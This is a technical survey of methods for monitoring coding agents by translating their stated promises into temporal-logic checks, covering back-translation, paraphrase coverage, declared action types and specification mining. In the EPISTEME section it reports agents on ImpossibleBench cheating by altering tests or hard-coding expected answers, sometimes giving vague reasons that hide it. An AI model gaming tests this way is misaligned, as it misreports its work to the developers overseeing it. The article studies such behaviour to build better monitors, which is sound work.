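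In ARTEMIS, the language model writes structured English, as users of the early robot systems did, and a program converts it into LTL formulas. The tool splits each requirement into parts so that the traces it shows involve only a few variables. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash on 218 requirements for ventilators, aircraft, robots and other systems, ARTEMIS was about 1.6 times as likely as the best competing method to include an acceptable formula among its first ten candidates. It needed at most 11 traces to settle a requirement, while LTLTalk, an earlier tool that separates candidates two at a time, needed up to 93. On average, though, ARTEMIS reduced the number of traces by less than half.

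These counts come from a simulated user who answered every question according to an expert's formula, so they leave out human mistakes. The researchers also added the experts' formulas to the candidates. Without those additions, the language model failed to produce an acceptable formula for 14 percent of the requirements within 1,000 attempts. When no candidate is acceptable, the questions can lead to a wrong formula that fits every answer. Trace generation took 19 seconds on average and over 40 minutes at worst, which is tolerable for a safety requirement but too slow for every remark an agent makes between two tool calls.

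With SynthTL, an older tool, people inspect the translation in pieces. In *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models*, Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel (2024) applied it to the specification of a bus, the wiring and rules by which parts of a chip exchange data. For one component, the language model's options could be combined into about 7 × 10¹⁶ formulas. A reviewer, who had to be able to read LTL, checked 96 small pieces and corrected 18 formulas and 11 ways of splitting a phrase. This produced a correct specification without the reviewer having to read the whole formula.

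SynthTL can also search for a combination of pieces that the hardware design satisfies. This makes sense when the design is probably right and the translation is in doubt. It would be a bad way to translate an agent's promise, because the agent would pass the check whenever its trace satisfied any possible reading of the promise.

### Translating the formula back into English

Developers won't want to answer questions about every promise, so some researchers have tried to automate the review. A language model can translate the formula back into English for comparison with the original sentence. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) hides the original from the translating model, because knowing the requirement can bias its reading. A model told that a list should be sorted may find sorting in a specification that demands less. A second model then compares the two English texts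 without seeing the formal version. In one example, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array, but the specification removed the last one. The first model described the specification accurately, and the second detected the mismatch.

The test set had 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four languages for proving facts about programs or mathematics. None of the four languages was a temporal logic. Almost a third of the pairs contained a harmless rewrite, so a model could not score well just by detecting edits. The score was the average of the share of faithful statements accepted and the share of faulty statements rejected.

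| Method | Score across the four languages |
|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 80–84% |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83–89% |
| claimcheck | 88–93% |

Most of the gain came from accepting more of the faithful statements. Compared with the single call that had the list, claimcheck caught slightly more of the faulty statements in Dafny (94.5 percent instead of 92.3) but fewer in the other three languages. In Lean, the share fell from 95.9 to 88.4 percent. Claimcheck is therefore better at avoiding needless corrections than at stopping bad conditions. When the first model could see the original, the share of faulty statements that claimcheck caught was 6 to 9 percentage points lower.

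The advantage also shrinks with better models. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model tested for the comparison, did about as well in a single call with the list as it did in a version of claimcheck that also showed it the formal statement. In an earlier experiment on Lean statements, which Amster and colleagues cite, back-translation did clearly worse than asking the same model directly.

Checking a formula by translating it back into English can miss ambiguity. A formula that only requires an earlier test run translates back as "whenever the agent commits, it has already run the tests". This matches "I'll run the tests before I commit", even if the agent meant a fresh run.

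VERIMED, the system for medical-device requirements in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, also translates the English version of a formula back into a formula, and a solver decides whether the two formulas are equivalent. All 64 haemodialysis requirements passed this check. Of the 144 requirements for a pain-relief pump, 135 passed on the first attempt and the other nine passed after one repair.

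Those results show only that the model's translations in the two directions agree with each other. If the model misreads a sentence but then describes its own wrong formula accurately, the second formula will match the first and the requirement will pass, because the solver never compares either formula with the original sentence.

Repeated translation catches a different problem, sentences that the model translates differently from one attempt to the next. It flagged 12 of the 64 requirements as ambiguous. After the model rewrote those 12 in more explicit wording, its translations agreed. That agreement may only mean that the rewriting settled on one reading, which might not be the intended one, so VERIMED shows the new wording to the user.

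The solver can also check the conditions themselves for defects. It checks whether a condition's trigger can ever occur, whether anything could violate the condition, and whether the other conditions already imply it. In the haemodialysis set, it found two redundant requirements. One concerned venous pressure below a limit, but another requirement already kept the pressure well above that limit. For a coding agent, the second check would reveal that the translator had grounded "the config files" to an empty list, since no trace could then break the promise. But a condition can pass all three checks and still not match what the agent meant.

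### Withholding doubtful translations

A translator can also decline to answer. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) describes Monty, a tool that can do this when turning English statements about Java methods into executable checks. A language model writes five candidate checks, and Monty has each one translated back into English. A model then scores whether this English version includes every clause of the original statement and adds nothing to it. Monty averages eight such scores and discards candidates whose average falls below a threshold. If one remaining candidate holds when the tool tests the code and another fails, Monty looks for an input on which their results differ and asks the programmer.

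Qwen2.5-Coder, a fairly small model, translated 75.0 percent of 416 statements correctly on its first attempt. With Monty, that figure rose only to 75.7 percent, but Monty withheld about 70 translations, and 91.6 percent of those it returned were correct. The benefit was almost entirely in fewer wrong answers. With Claude Opus 4.8, on a smaller sample, 92.6 percent of returned translations were correct, compared with 90.6 percent of the model's first attempts.

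Monty did much worse on 66 false statements about the code. With Qwen2.5-Coder, it returned 22 translations, and only 5 were correct. Liu and colleagues suspect that language models tend to write checks that the code would pass. A broken promise likewise doesn't match the agent's behaviour, so a translator that can see the agent's trace may tend to interpret the promise as one the agent kept. This is another reason to settle the translation before the run.

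ConformalNL2LTL, which Wang, Sundarsingh and colleagues introduced in 2025, decides when to abstain using a method that comes with a statistical guarantee. As English and colleagues describe it, the system breaks translation into a series of questions, each of which yields a piece of the formula. It keeps a piece if its confidence is above a cut-off and otherwise asks a person. The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, which uses examples with known answers to keep the error rate below a chosen level. The guarantee holds on average for sentences like those in the examples, so it does not establish that any particular promise was translated correctly. The dataset consists of 1,000 robot tasks, so the guarantee would not automatically extend to a coding agent's remarks.

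When a translation is withheld, the monitor has no check for that promise and should list it as unchecked. Otherwise, a developer who sees no violation might assume that the agent kept the promise.

### Errors that translator and judge share

Suppose the translator takes "I won't touch the config files" to mean that the agent won't edit them. The resulting check would let the agent delete one. The back-translation is "the agent never edits a config file", and a judge that treats "touch" and "edit" as synonyms will accept it. Five repeated translations may all agree, the solver will detect no problem, and the translator's confidence may be high.

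Using different models for translation and review could help if they misunderstand different things. The claimcheck experiments can't show whether they do, because nearly all the faulty statements came from deliberate changes, such as negating a claim or shifting a number, rather than from a model's misreading.

A proposition's name can also hide an error. If a formula contains the proposition config_edit, a model will naturally translate it as "edits a config file", even if the definition covers only one folder. Amster and colleagues met a related problem in mathematics, where some statements referred to an answer defined elsewhere, so they inserted the answer before the comparison. Similarly, the model that translates a monitor's formula back should see the list of files and actions each proposition covers, not just its name.

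Separating traces don't solve this problem either, since they show only differences between candidates. If every candidate equates touching with editing, no question will involve deletion. A developer can address this by writing a few test traces before seeing any formula, including one in which the agent deletes settings.yaml. VLTL-Bench supplies two traces for each sentence, one that should pass and one that should fail, but two may be too few. For the test promise, an obvious pair is "test, commit" and "commit" alone. The first passes and the second fails under both readings of the promise, so the pair can't show which reading a formula expresses.

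## Do different wordings of one intention give the same check?

An agent can announce the same intention in many ways. "I won't touch the config files", "I'll leave the config alone" and "no settings changes" should all give the monitor the same condition. Paraphrase coverage measures how often that happens. Take one intention, write a condition φ that expresses it correctly, and collect n wordings of it. Then

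coverage = (number of wordings whose translation is equivalent to φ) / n

where "equivalent" again means that no trace separates the two conditions. If eight of ten wordings lead to the right condition, coverage is 80 percent. An average over many intentions can hide one promise that the translator nearly always gets wrong, so the lowest value is worth reporting too. Agents also favour some wordings over others, and a phrase that makes up half of an agent's announcements should count for half of the score.

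Translating a promise into a condition can fail in three ways. First, the translator may produce no usable condition, because the formula is malformed or a phrase has nothing to refer to, and the monitor can then list the promise as unchecked. Second, the translator may get one wording wrong and the others right, which a developer could discover by translating several rewordings and comparing the results. Third, the translator may turn every wording into the same wrong condition, which the comparison would miss because the results agree.

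*LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) calls a translator robust to rephrasing if rewordings of a sentence produce the same formula, even if that formula is wrong. One test gave Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, three sentences whose correct translation is G (message → F delivered), first with a plain prompt and then with grammar checks and a few similar translated examples.

| Sentence | Plain prompt | With grammar checks and examples |
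|---|---|---|
| Every message is eventually delivered. | G F delivered | correct |
| Every message will sooner or later be delivered. | G F delivered | correct |
| No message is left undelivered. | G (X delivered → F delivered) | G delivered |
| Robustness to rephrasing | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Coverage | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

"G F delivered" means that deliveries keep happening, so one lost message wouldn't violate it. The plain prompt's third formula is true of every possible trace, so nothing could violate it. The plain prompt is as robust as the other set-up by this definition, but only the other set-up produces useful checks.

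### Three sentences that only look like paraphrases

Coverage depends on deciding which sentences express the same intention, and this is easy to get wrong. A coding agent might say any of these:

| Sentence | Condition |
|---|---|
| "I won't commit until I've tested." | not commit W test |
| "I'll test and then commit." | F (test and F commit) |
| "Whenever I test, I'll commit afterwards." | G (test → F commit) |

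The first wording only restricts commits, so an agent that never commits satisfies it. The second requires a test run and a later commit. One such pair is enough, and taken literally, the wording allows an extra commit before the test run. The third applies to every test run but doesn't require any. Four short traces, with one event per moment, show the differences.

| Trace | Won't commit until tested | Test and then commit | Commit after every test |
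|---|---|---|---|
| edit | kept | broken | kept |
| edit, test | kept | broken | broken |
| test, commit, test | kept | kept | broken |
| commit, test, commit | broken | kept | kept |

In the first row, the third promise is kept only because no test ever ran, which is called vacuous satisfaction. In the second row, probably the most common case in practice, the tests fail and the agent stops and reports the problem. An agent that said "I won't commit until I've tested" has kept its word, but it would fail a check based on either of the other two sentences.

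For any two of the three conditions, each accepts some behaviour that the other rejects, so none is a stricter version of another. A monitor that used the wrong condition could miss real violations and also raise false alarms.

Suppose a test set nevertheless listed all three sentences as wordings of "not commit W test". A translator that rendered each sentence accurately would score one third, while one that turned every sentence about testing and committing into that formula would score 100 percent.

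In *Data-Efficient Learning of Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translators*, Pan, Chou and Berenson (2023) asked GPT-3 for ten rewordings of a command to visit either the blue or the red room and end up in the yellow one. One rewording began "To get to the yellow room, you must go through" and then named the other two rooms as alternatives. Read literally, that sentence states a condition on reaching the yellow room and doesn't tell the robot to go there. It is still clear enough as a command, since nobody would mention the yellow room otherwise. An agent's announcement often lacks that kind of context, so "To commit, I have to run the tests first" may or may not mean that the agent intends to commit.

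The person who writes φ can make the same mistakes. Greenman and Saarinen surveyed both researchers and learners for *Little Tricky Logic* and found that people made most of their errors when translating English into LTL.

### How researchers build sets of wordings

Different wordings can come from people. In the Lang2LTL study, Liu and colleagues call a system robust to paraphrasing if it saw only "Go to chase" in training and still interprets "Visit chase" correctly (Chase is a bank). To test this, researchers hold back a random selection of the human commands from training. This test is fairly mild because the system has already seen other wordings of the same formula. Liu and colleagues measure performance on unseen formulas separately. Human data also contains mistakes. Pan and colleagues found a crowdworker's command to push a chair into the purple room paired with a formula about the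 blue room.

Language models produce rewordings faster and in stranger forms. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote ten candidate rewordings in each of five styles for each of 40 robot tasks. One rewording of a task to pick up a bowl and place it on a plate began "what i want is the black bowl" and later contained a spelling mistake. A different model judged whether each candidate kept the original meaning, and a program discarded candidates whose embeddings were too far from the original's. The embedding test is a weak safeguard for promises about order. "I'll test before I commit" and "I'll commit before I test" contain the same words and would probably have very similar embeddings, so the judge has to catch the difference.

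Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, used a stricter filter. They had three models check each rewording and discarded it if any model objected. In a sample of 210 rewordings, the filter removed 24 of the 25 that human annotators had objected to, along with 17 that the annotators had accepted. This trade-off is sensible for measuring coverage, because keeping a false paraphrase distorts the score, while losing a true one only makes the set smaller. For promises, example traces would give an even more precise filter, which would group two sentences together only if people accept the same traces under both.

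Controlled edits change one thing at a time, so researchers can tell what caused a failure. Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, wrote 60 fixed rules for rewording mathematical statements, such as replacing "if … then" with "whenever". Such rules don't always carry over to other subjects. The two phrasings are interchangeable in mathematics, but "If I edit the parser, I'll run the tests" could be about a single occasion, while "Whenever I edit the parser" covers every edit.

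A good set also needs edits that do change the meaning, since otherwise a translator that ignored half the sentence could do well. For the coding agent, three kinds matter most:

- Negation: "I'll edit the config files" against "I won't edit the config files".
- Order: "I'll test before I commit" against "I'll commit before I test".
- Scope: "I'll stop unless both the tests and the type checker pass" against "I'll stop only if both fail".

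Scope is the hardest of these because ordinary English often leaves it ambiguous. "When the tests and the type checker don't pass, I'll stop" could mean either of the last two sentences. Andresel and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a benchmark sentence, "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually". In the benchmark's reading, one failure is enough. Their translator produced that reading when its stored examples included a near-copy of the sentence, and the other reading, in which both must fail, without it. When they changed the formula stored with the example, the translation changed to match. A project could use this by storing its own conventions as translated examples.

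### How much does the wording matter?

Direct measurements for temporal logic are scarce, and *LTLGuard* tests only a handful of sentences. "Requests are not granted" gave the correct G (not granted), but "requests shall not be granted" and "no request shall be granted" gave G (not request), which forbids making a request at all. For an agent, the equivalent mistake would turn a promise not to approve any changes into a promise that nobody will propose one.

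Pan and colleagues found that varied training data can make a translator much more accurate. They trained one version on stiff, rule-generated English and another on GPT-3's rewordings of it, then tested both on commands that people had written. Training on the rewordings raised accuracy from 29 to 69 percent for drone commands and from 53 to 78 percent for commands about moving between rooms. Accuracy barely changed on a third set, which had only five formulas.

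Feng and colleagues studied translation into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Most inconsistencies arose because at least one of the two formal statements in a pair failed to compile, leaving no usable output. Pairs that did compile were largely equivalent. The overall figures seem to conflict, however. They report that 19 to 56 percent of pairs were consistent but that both statements compiled in only 7 to 21 percent, although a pair with a failed statement is supposed to count as inconsistent.

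Wording can change which translator scores best. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026), a specialised system, ProofBridge, beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 4.1 points on the original text of one benchmark, but Gemini scored higher on all four reworded versions.

Robots that act directly on English instructions, without first translating them into a formula, can be extremely sensitive to wording. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested seven configurations of such models on 4,092 rewordings of 43 types. Success fell by 23 to 52 percentage points compared with the original instructions. New names for objects, such as "cooktop" for "stove", lowered success more than new ways of phrasing the action. This fits English and colleagues' finding that translators handle sentence structure much better than they link phrases to objects.

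Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, deliberately searched for rewordings that have large effects on robot models' success rates. One model succeeded every time with "switch on the stove" and 2 percent of the time with "switch on the hot plate". With another, changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised success by 44 percentage points. Both examples come from that search, so they don't represent typical rewordings.

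Stable performance isn't always a good sign either. Watts and Cui cite LIBERO-PRO, an earlier benchmark on which neither rewording the instructions nor replacing them with nonsense made a difference, because the robot repeated a memorised movement regardless of the text. A translator could similarly return the most common formula for any sentence that mentions tests and commits. Edits that change a sentence's meaning would reveal this, because the formula would stay the same.

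Results also depend on how the test is designed. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found that two tests of language robustness gave conflicting results for the same robot models, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without the list of wordings tested.

Instead of compiling a formula, a developer could give the agent's sentence and the trace to a model judge, but Jeung and colleagues' results suggest that the verdict could still depend on the wording. Their judges scored the progress in each robot's attempt at a task from 1 to 5, once for each of about nine wordings of the goal. The table gives the share of attempts that received both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5).

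| Judge | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Goal described instead of action, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% | 33% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| RoboReward-4B | 3% | 7% | 9% |

This table counts an attempt if even one of its scores differs. For any single rewording, GPT-5.1 reversed its original judgement in 4 to 10 percent of cases. Newer general models may be more consistent, but larger ones weren't reliably so in this experiment, and the most consistent judge in the table was a small model trained specifically to score robots. A compiled condition has the advantage that wording can affect it only once, during translation, and a person can inspect the result before the run starts.

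### Asking the agent for a fixed form

If free wording causes the trouble, the monitor could require more regular wording. Watts and Cui tried a mild version of this with robots. They scored thousands of phrasings, had a language model summarise the results as 10 to 20 rules (such as keeping "plate" and never writing "dish"), and used the rules to rewrite each instruction once before the robot started. On tasks not used to make the rules, success rose by 16 to 27 percent relative to the unmodified instructions. Rewriting an agent's promises this way could change what they commit the agent to, since a rule that turned every sentence about testing and committing into "I won't commit until I've tested" would remove any promise to commit.

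The agent itself could also state its decision in a fixed form. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, shows how much this can change a measurement. Language models played poker in a simulator. Some were told to think step by step, write a line beginning with "DECISION:" and then output their action in a format the simulator could execute. Wang used two programs to find the stated decision, which was then compared with the action. One searched the prose for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match. The other read the decision line.

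| | Mismatch, from prose | Decisions read from prose | Mismatch, from decision line | Decisions read from line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |

The prose parser erred because players discuss options they don't choose. Suppose a model writes, "I should raise here, although against a cautious opponent it's often best to call", and then raises. The last matching phrase is "best to call", so the program records a broken intention even though the model did what it said it should. Nearly all the apparent inconsistency came from errors like this.

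The comparison used only one crude parser, and a language model reading the same prose would surely do better. The player also writes the decision line just before the action, in the same response, so the low mismatch is weak evidence about whether an agent will keep a promise made fifty tool calls earlier. Models don't always use a fixed form when asked, either. A third model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, produced the decision line in only 62 percent of its responses.

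A fixed form also made it possible to check whether a decision followed from the player's stated rule. In a second experiment, players had to state their estimated chance of winning, the minimum chance at which calling would pay off, the rule they were applying and their decision. One Claude Haiku 4.5 player gave its chance as 0.42 and the minimum as 0.167, restated a rule under which it should raise, then announced a call and made it. Its behaviour passes a check that compares the action with the announced decision but fails one that compares the decision with the stated rule.

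Wang could analyse 653 of this model's wrong decisions. About a third were of this kind, and in almost all of those the player was more cautious than its rule. A monitor therefore needs a rule for which line counts as the statement of intent. Suppose an agent writes "I only commit when the tests pass" and then, after a failed test run, writes "Next step: commit". A check based on the first line would flag the commit, while a check based on the second would allow it.

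### Declaring a type for every command

Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, applied the idea to coding agents. Their software runs a shell command only if the agent declares one of seven types of action and gives a reason in free text. It compares the project's files before and after the command, then checks the declared type against the changes.

| Declared type | Meaning | The check contradicts it if |
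|---|---|---|
| collect-info, test-hypothesis, verify | reading, experimenting, re-running a check on finished work | the command changed a file |
| revert | undoing an earlier change | it touched a file that no earlier declared change had altered |
| cleanup | removing the agent's own temporary files | it created or modified a file, or deleted one the agent hadn't made |
| setup, change-state | preparing the environment, making a lasting change | (a change-state command that changes nothing gets only a warning) |

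An agent might call a command an experiment when the command disables a line in a test file. The text of the command may look harmless, but the changed file shows that the declaration is false. The software keeps its record outside the agent's workspace, so the agent can't edit it.

Bobadilla and colleagues tried this on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. Two open models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, completed 400 runs and cheated in 49, either by altering the tests or by tailoring the code to the faulty ones. The researchers count 44 of the 49, or 90 percent, as exposed.

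The type check contributed almost nothing to that figure. In all 44 runs, the agent disclosed the cheating in its free-text reason. One agent, for example, said it would replace a formula with a "hardcoded lookup table of expected values". The check contradicted the declared type in only three runs, all among the 44. In the other five runs, the reasons were too vague to reveal the cheating. Three of these agents edited a test and said only that the test was wrong.

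This is partly because agents mostly changed code with file-editing tools, for which the software assigns the type "change-state" itself. The agent doesn't declare a type for these edits, so there is no claim for its behaviour to contradict. The researchers point out that requiring a declaration would extend the check to file edits. This would help with an agent that disguised an edit as something else. But an agent that hard-coded the expected answers could truthfully declare "change-state", because it made a lasting change to the code. None of the seven types separates an honest fix from a dishonest one.

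So the result depends on people reading prose, which the fixed types were meant to make unnecessary. Two raters judged whether each reason disclosed the cheating, and initially agreed on 46 of the 49 runs. They read only runs that mechanical rules had already identified as cheating, so the experiment doesn't show how often a reader would wrongly suspect an honest run. The agents faced no consequences for what they wrote. If developers used the stated reasons to block or train agents, the reasons might become less informative.

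### What a fixed vocabulary can't express

Within its limits, a fixed vocabulary solves the paraphrase problem. Someone writes each condition once, every declaration of the same type leads to the same check, and the software can reject a missing declaration before the agent acts. Declarations are also easy to count. In the EPISTEME runs, for example, the agents declared 96 percent of their shell commands read-only.

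The drawback is that the seven types can't express most of the promises in this field's standard examples. Each type describes a single command that is about to run, but "I won't touch the config files" covers every later command and names particular files, and "I'll run the tests before I commit" relates two commands to each other. An agent restricted to the seven types could state neither promise, so a monitor that read only the types would have no check for either.

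A richer form could have slots, such as "never [action] [files]" and "no [action] until [action]". These templates can express order and negation again, but they also bring back the grounding problem, since one agent may fill a slot with "settings.yaml" and another with "the settings folder". Each added template gives the agent another chance to choose the wrong one. The agent now translates its own intention, and it can confuse "no commit until test" with "test, then commit" as easily as a separate program can.

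It therefore makes sense to keep the sentence alongside the form, as EPISTEME does with its types and reasons. If the agent tells the developer "I'll leave the config alone" but fills in a form that covers only the order of tests and commits, the monitor can still report every declared promise as kept after the agent rewrites settings.yaml. Comparing the two before the run would reveal the missing promise in time for the agent to add it.

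## Can conditions be learned from recorded behaviour?

A program can derive conditions from what agents have done, as well as by translating what an agent said. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes two main ways to obtain a temporal-logic specification: a person states it, or a program learns it from examples of good and possibly bad behaviour. Software engineers call the learning approach specification mining, and turned to it because programmers rarely write specifications, while running programs produce plenty of traces. A coding agent may likewise have left hundreds of traces before it makes the promise that a developer wants to check.

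### Filling in templates

*Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) catalogues the few patterns that many specifications follow, such as absence (an event never happens) and response (one event always follows another). A pattern can also apply to only part of a run. For example, "No config edits before the commit" becomes F commit → (not config_edit U commit).

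A miner uses such patterns as templates with blanks. *General LTL Specification Mining* (Lemieux, Park and Beschastnikh, 2015) introduced Texada, a miner that accepts any LTL formula as a template. Texada fills the blanks with every combination of events from the log and checks each resulting formula against the traces.

In these four traces of a coding agent, "list" means that the agent lists the files in a folder. Trace 2 is the running example, and trace 4 ends early because the tests failed.

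| Trace | Events |
|---|---|
| 1 | list, edit, test, commit |
| 2 | edit, test, edit, commit |
| 3 | edit, list, test, commit |
| 4 | edit, test |

The template "x is always followed by y" is G (x → X F y). To score a candidate rule, Lemieux and Beschastnikh, in *Investigating Program Behavior Using the Texada LTL Specifications Miner*, count the moments at which it could fail, which here are the occurrences of x. The rule's support is the number of those moments at which it holds, and its confidence is the support divided by the total. Four events give 12 ordered pairs, and these five score highest:

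| Candidate rule | Could fail | Support | Counterexamples | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| list, later test | 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| list, later commit | 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| edit, later test | 5 | 4 | 1 (trace 2) | 80% |
| edit, later commit | 5 | 4 | 1 (trace 4) | 80% |
| test, later commit | 4 | 3 | 1 (trace 4) | 75% |

By default, Texada keeps only rules with 100 percent confidence. Both rules it keeps here are coincidences, since listing files has nothing to do with testing or committing. It drops the sensible rule, to test after editing, because of one exception. Lowering the threshold to 80 percent would restore that rule and "edit, later commit", but the two coincidental rules would remain.

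The template "x always precedes y", or not y W x, does better. Three rules hold on all four traces: no commit before a test, no commit before an edit, and no test before an edit. The first is the earlier-test reading of the agent's promise. A miner that requires 100 percent confidence could not find the fresh-test reading here, because trace 2 violates it. "No test before an edit" is probably another accident of these traces, since an agent may well run the tests first to see the bug.

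*Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (2026) notes that measures like confidence tend not to distinguish events that occur together from events that imply one another. It uses a shuffle test, which destroys one kind of structure in the data while keeping the rest. If the events within traces 1 and 3 were randomly ordered, "list" would come before "commit" in both a quarter of the time. The perfect score for "list, later commit" is therefore weak evidence. A log with 42 kinds of event has 1,722 ordered pairs, so some will score well by chance.

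More traces help, but only if the behaviour in them varies. Lemieux and Beschastnikh mined 87 traces of a program using a stack, where "push" adds an item and "pop" removes the most recently added one. In every trace, a pop came before the first push. If this pattern were made a requirement, it would forbid adding anything to a new stack before trying to remove something.

*Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) describes a method that learns only the states every successful run must pass through, using two to ten agent traces. In the example, the three traces that reach a commit all contain an edit and a test, while listing is optional. With only traces 1 and 3, listing would also appear essential.

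### Inferring an automaton

An automaton is a diagram of states joined by arrows, and each arrow is labelled with an event. It accepts a trace if following the arrows that match the trace's events, in order, leads from the start state to an accepting state. One automaton can summarise a whole procedure, including loops and alternative routes, whereas a template relates a few events.

Ammons, Bodík and Larus, in *Mining Specifications* (2002), inferred automata from programs' calls to software libraries. Their method has five steps:

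1. Record each call with its arguments and result.
2. Link each call that produces a value, such as a network connection, to the calls that use it.
3. Pick out small groups of linked calls around a type of call that the user has chosen.
4. Replace particular values with standard names, so that connection 7 in one group and connection 10 in another both become "x".
5. Arrange the groups in a branching tree, merge points that are likely to have the same continuations, and delete arrows that the groups rarely use.

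Standard names let the automaton express conditions about a single object, much as VIGIL's variables do for "I'll back up each file before I edit it."

Deleting rare arrows assumes that common behaviour is usually correct. Ammons and colleagues tested this assumption on desktop programs with copy and paste. Under a written convention, these programs were supposed to pass along the time of the event, such as a mouse click, that made them claim the selected text. The researchers could not recover this rule by mining all the traces together, because several programs broke it.

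They then started from one program's trace and added the others one at a time, with an expert inspecting any trace that didn't fit. Four of the 15 later traces fitted. Of the other 11, six came from correct programs that the mined rule was still too narrow to cover, three from harmless uses that the convention hadn't allowed for, and two from programs with bugs. The final automaton closely matched the written convention, but only because an expert had excluded the violating traces. If a coding agent often commits without testing, a miner without such help may learn that this is normal.

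Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, applied a simpler method to language-model agents, using 12 public datasets that included software repair, web browsing and customer service. They merged all points that follow the same kind of action, leaving one state per kind of action plus a starting state, and dropped most arrows that occurred only once. The automata had 7 to 43 states and could follow, on average, at least 99.7 percent of the steps in traces held back for testing.

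How well a run fitted the automaton did not predict whether the agent succeeded. Measures that also used the probability of each step predicted success much better, scoring up to 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple monitor flagged failing runs of the coding agent SWE-agent about a third of the way through. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of failures caught, was 0.904. Flagging every run would have scored slightly higher, at 0.914, because 84 percent of the runs failed.

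These automata can't represent the test promise, because their states record only the last action. From the four example traces, the method would learn that a run can start with an edit and that a commit can follow an edit. The learned automaton would therefore accept "edit, commit", a run without a test. Dropping transitions seen only once would remove the step from edit to commit, but the automaton would then reject the running example.

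### Finding the smallest formula that separates good from bad

Templates limit a miner to formula shapes chosen in advance. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, instead search all LTL formulas, starting with the smallest, for one that is true of every trace labelled good and false of every trace labelled bad.

A formula's size is its number of distinct subformulas. "F test" has size 2, for "test" and "F test". For each size n, starting from 1, the program describes the search as a puzzle with true-or-false variables, which represent

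- the symbol at each of the n positions in the unknown formula,
- the positions that supply each operator's arguments, and
- the truth of each subformula at each moment of each trace.

Constraints fix the meaning of the operators and require the whole formula to be true at the start of every good trace and false at the start of every bad one. A program called a SAT solver then searches for values that meet all the constraints. If it finds some, they define a formula. Otherwise, n increases by one.

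Without the preference for small formulas, the problem would have a useless solution, a long formula that simply lists the differences between the traces. But the smallest formula can also miss the point, as it does here when the examples arrive one at a time:

| Examples | Smallest formula |
|---|---|
| Good: "edit, test, commit" and "test, commit". Bad: "edit, commit" | F test |
| Add a bad trace: "commit, test" | edit U test |
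| Add a good trace: "read, test, commit" | one of size 4, such as not commit U test |

"F test" would accept a test after the commit. "Edit U test" allows only edits before the first test. The last formula is close to the earlier-test reading, but it requires a test even if the agent never commits. A good trace with neither a test nor a commit would rule that formula out.

Several formulas can tie for smallest, and Neider and Gavran's method may return any of them. It also slows down as the number of examples grows, and often runs out of time on artificial problems with more than about 2,000 traces. A faster version solves small subsets and combines the answers in a decision tree. It finished all 192 test problems in an average of 21 seconds each, with formulas about 1.4 times as large. Both versions assume correct labels, so a single mislabelled trace can lead to a wrong formula. *Learning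 Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021) addresses this with a solver that satisfies as many constraints as possible rather than all of them.

Someone also has to supply the bad traces. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoSpec* that users already label agents' behaviour when they approve or reject proposed actions. Their program starts with an expert's safety rules, collects the labelled traces that the rules misjudge, and finds which properties distinguish the missed dangers from the false alarms. It then tries edits to the rules, keeps the best one, and repeats the process until the score stops improving. It might produce a rule that blocks destructive file commands unless they affect only temporary files.

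On 291 traces, the rules reached F1 scores of 0.98 for agents that run code and 0.93 for simulated robots after four or five rounds of editing, with up to 94 percent fewer false alarms. But each rule judges a single event in its local context, so the method suits rules like "don't delete system files" better than rules like "test before you commit".

### Using past runs to interpret a promise

Mining can help a translator even if nobody adopts the mined rules, because it produces a list of the events that occur in an agent's work. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) sorted the actions in 120 runs of three coding agents (2,822 steps) into categories before mining them for sequences. Cho and colleagues needed between 6 and 42 kinds of action per dataset.

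VIGIL takes its vocabulary from the run it is judging, but a list of categories from earlier runs is available before the agent starts. "Run the tests" would therefore match an entry even if the agent never ran them. The categories need the right level of detail, though. If an agent does everything through one shell tool and the miner records only the tool's name, a test and a commit look like the same event.

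Past runs can also help to choose between readings. *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) uses a sentence to narrow the search to a few formulas, and examples can then eliminate some of those. If a developer has already reviewed old traces, they may not need to answer any new questions. For example, a developer who rejected trace 2 because its commit contained untested code has already ruled out the earlier-test reading.

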